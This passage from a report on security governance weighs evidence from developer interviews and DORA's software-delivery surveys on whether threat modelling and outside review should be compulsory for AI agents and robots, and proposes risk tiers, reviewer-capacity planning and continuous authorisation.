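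Their organisations were also less opposed to compulsion than the advice suggests, and some required threat modelling for critical applications. They objected to requiring it everywhere, which is a much weaker claim than opposing all compulsion and is probably correct.

#### Volunteers with no time

Kaur, Powers and colleagues interviewed 25 open-source developers for *Threat modeling is very formal, it's very technical* (2025). Almost all of them looked for threats in an ad hoc way, for example by thinking about attackers as they wrote code or by running through a memorised list. Only a few followed a structured method. More than half did no threat modelling for at least one of their projects. Open-source developers in general probably do even less threat modelling, because the researchers chose people who had already thought about threats and mostly approached projects where security mattered.

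Many of the developers work in their spare time, and some worried that a formal process would drive other volunteers away. One said that threat modelling "doesn't sound that much fun". Employers can pay staff for the time, so this objection is not a reason for a hospital or a bank to avoid a rule. But no customer can impose a rule on volunteers, so a company that builds its robots on free software such as ROS has to examine that software or accept the risk.

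One developer had seen people use security frameworks "to fool themselves into thinking they're secure" because they had ticked every box. The researchers did not test how many threats anyone found, so they cannot say whether the ad hoc approach does any better. One large, company-backed project had found a useful compromise. Its security team worked with outside auditors on a structured threat model and turned the results into a checklist, which every developer then used when reviewing code. The developers did not have to learn the method, and the security team could update the list whenever someone reported a new flaw.

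### Outside approval in software development

The evidence against outside approval comes mainly from DORA, Google's research programme on how companies develop and release software. For *Accelerate* (2019), DORA surveyed people in the industry about how their organisations approve software changes. Respondents whose organisations required a senior manager or an outside board to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. DORA found no evidence that a lower share of changes failed at these organisations.

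They suggest that approvals can even make failures worse. If each release has to wait for a board, a team will save up its changes and release many at once, and a large release is riskier and harder to repair than a small one. The report says that the data support this explanation. (It also says that earlier research found heavy approval processes "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which taken literally means that they went with fewer failures. From the context, this is presumably a slip.)

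The figure of 2.6 is weaker evidence against compulsory review than it looks. DORA measures performance partly by how often a team releases software and how long a change takes to reach users, so an approval that takes a week lowers performance almost by definition. Poor performance could also lead to more approvals, since organisations often add them after bad releases, as the DORA researchers point out. A survey taken at one moment cannot show which caused the other.

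The finding about failures is harder to dismiss, but it does not concern security. DORA defines a failed change as one that causes trouble for users and needs repair. The gym software in Andrew's case let customers cancel each other's bookings, and a release with that flaw would have counted as a success until somebody complained. Outside approval could therefore prevent security flaws, or fail to prevent them, without affecting DORA's figures.

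The approval in the survey also differed from a security review. A board may sign off changes without ever touching the system, while a security reviewer tries to break it. DORA's researchers accept that no individual should control a whole process. They recommend that a colleague on the same team check each change, with automatic tests to catch common mistakes. This requires fewer resources than an outside board, but the colleague has the same deadline and much the same knowledge as the person who wrote the change, so peer review will not help against prompt injection if nobody on the team has thought about it.

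Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be among the best performers. This suggests that some of the harm comes from confusion and could be fixed without removing the approval step. DORA's *State of DevOps 2018* (2018) also found high performers in both heavily regulated and unregulated industries, and listed bringing security into development earlier as one of the practices that drive high performance.

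Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* (2020) is broadly consistent with DORA's findings. In their survey, the firms that managed changes best relied on automated testing and had much less manual approval. Both companies sell tools for automating such work, so they have a commercial interest in this result.

### Reducing the costs of compulsion

The most serious objection to a rule that only requires a document is that teams can treat it as box-ticking, because a bad threat model satisfies the rule as well as a good one. A reviewer can make this harder by choosing one threat from the list and asking to see the protection working, which takes about an hour. Asking what the team changed because of the threat model also helps. If the team changed nothing, its design may already have been excellent, but more often it treated the exercise as paperwork.

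The main practical problem with outside approval is a shortage of reviewers. Some of the Dutch security teams could not support every development team that needed them. They were busy with a backlog of high-risk applications already in use, so they often reached a system too late to change its design. Making review compulsory without hiring more reviewers would have lengthened the backlog.

Suppose an organisation starts 60 AI and robot projects a year and has one reviewer, who can spend 40 weeks a year on reviews. If every project gets a full two-week review, the work takes 120 weeks, and the reviewer falls two years further behind every year. With risk tiers, the reviewer might do 6 full two-week reviews and 18 standard one-week reviews, and spend an hour on each of the other 36 projects, for a total of about 31 weeks.

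The reviewer still needs some spare time. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, where requests arrive at random, the average wait is *u*/(1 − *u*) times the length of an average review, where *u* is the share of time the reviewer is busy. The average wait is four times the length of a review when the reviewer is 80% busy, and nineteen times at 95%. If a manager assigned more reviews to a reviewer who was free one day a week, and this made the reviewer 95% busy, teams would wait almost five times as long.

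A deadline for reviewers does not work by itself, because a ten-day limit will produce hasty reviews if the reviewer has too much to do. The organisation also has to decide what happens when the reviewer misses the deadline. Automatic approval is reasonable for a low-risk tool with standard settings. For a robot that could injure someone, the request should go to the approving official, who can borrow a reviewer from elsewhere or postpone the launch.

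Placing security staff inside development teams shortens the wait for review, because they know the system and can raise a problem as soon as the design is drawn. The New York study suggests that ordinary technical staff can do part of this job after very little training, though the Dutch practitioners thought most teams would still need an expert to spot what they had missed. A security specialist who helped design a system and works closely with its developers is no longer independent, so someone else should review systems in the highest tier.

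Automated checks can examine every change without making anyone wait. They are good at finding known mistakes, such as an outdated component or a password left in the code, but poor at finding flaws in a design. In DORA's 2019 survey, only 31% of the best performers and 15% of the worst used automated security tests.

Some staff will avoid any review that takes up their time, as teams did at some of the companies AWS interviewed. Making review compulsory makes this worse if the only penalty is a reprimand, because people then have a reason to hide projects they would otherwise have mentioned. Withholding logins and network access works better, as it does for registration, provided harmless systems get approval quickly.

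False assurance is harder to deal with. Compulsory review will produce many approved systems, and people will treat approval as proof of safety, as DJI's customers could easily have done with its three certificates. If that makes operators less watchful, a weak review could be worse than no review, though none of these studies measured this effect. The organisation can limit it by making sure operators know which risks the official accepted.

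### AI agents and robots

None of the New York, Dutch, DORA or open-source studies was about AI agents or robots. The results on threat modelling probably apply to them fairly well, because most of the flaws behind the 2022 to 2026 incidents were ordinary. A hospital's robot team could do what the New York volunteers did in an afternoon, but it would be unwise to expect the same results, because Cyber Command's staff averaged nearly 15 years of experience in computing and security.

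The argument for leaving threat modelling to developers is weaker for robots. Security experts who work on vehicles and industrial plants told Jamil and colleagues that they usually did the threat modelling themselves, using information from the developers, who took no active part. Verreydt and colleagues suggest this may be because people from office IT do not know the physical side well. Their study included only one person who worked with industrial equipment, and that person complained about IT departments that imposed their policies on machines they did not understand. A robot's reviewer therefore has to understand both machines and attackers, and such people are presumably even scarcer than ordinary security reviewers.

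DORA's findings apply least well to AI and robotic systems. Its advice to replace outside approval with peer review and automated checks is sensible for a website, where the team can notice a failure quickly and restore the previous version in minutes. It is much riskier for a robot that could break someone's wrist, or for an agent that could delete a stranger's records. When mistakes can't be undone, checking beforehand is worth the delay even if it prevents only a few of them.

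But AI systems also change often, and a rule that sent every new prompt or software update to a board would bring back the delays that DORA describes. Continuous authorisation avoids most of these delays. The team can make changes within agreed limits after automatic tests and a colleague's review, and needs the official's approval only for changes beyond those limits.

On this evidence, it is reasonable to require a threat model for every system on the register, though it may be only half a page for a harmless one. It takes a few hours, and organisations that would otherwise do nothing have the most to gain. The evidence does not support requiring outside approval for every system. Nobody has measured how much harm such approval prevents, so the argument for requiring it for systems that could seriously injure someone or do something irreversible is that the possible harm is large and the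 implementer has little incentive to pay for a review.

A large organisation could run its own test of compulsory review. It will probably have to introduce the rule one department at a time anyway, so it could draw lots to decide which departments start first. After a year, the same outside testers could count the serious flaws in a sample of systems from departments that have started and departments still waiting, without knowing which systems had been reviewed. This count would be a better measure than reported breaches, which are rare and which a careful department is more likely to notice.
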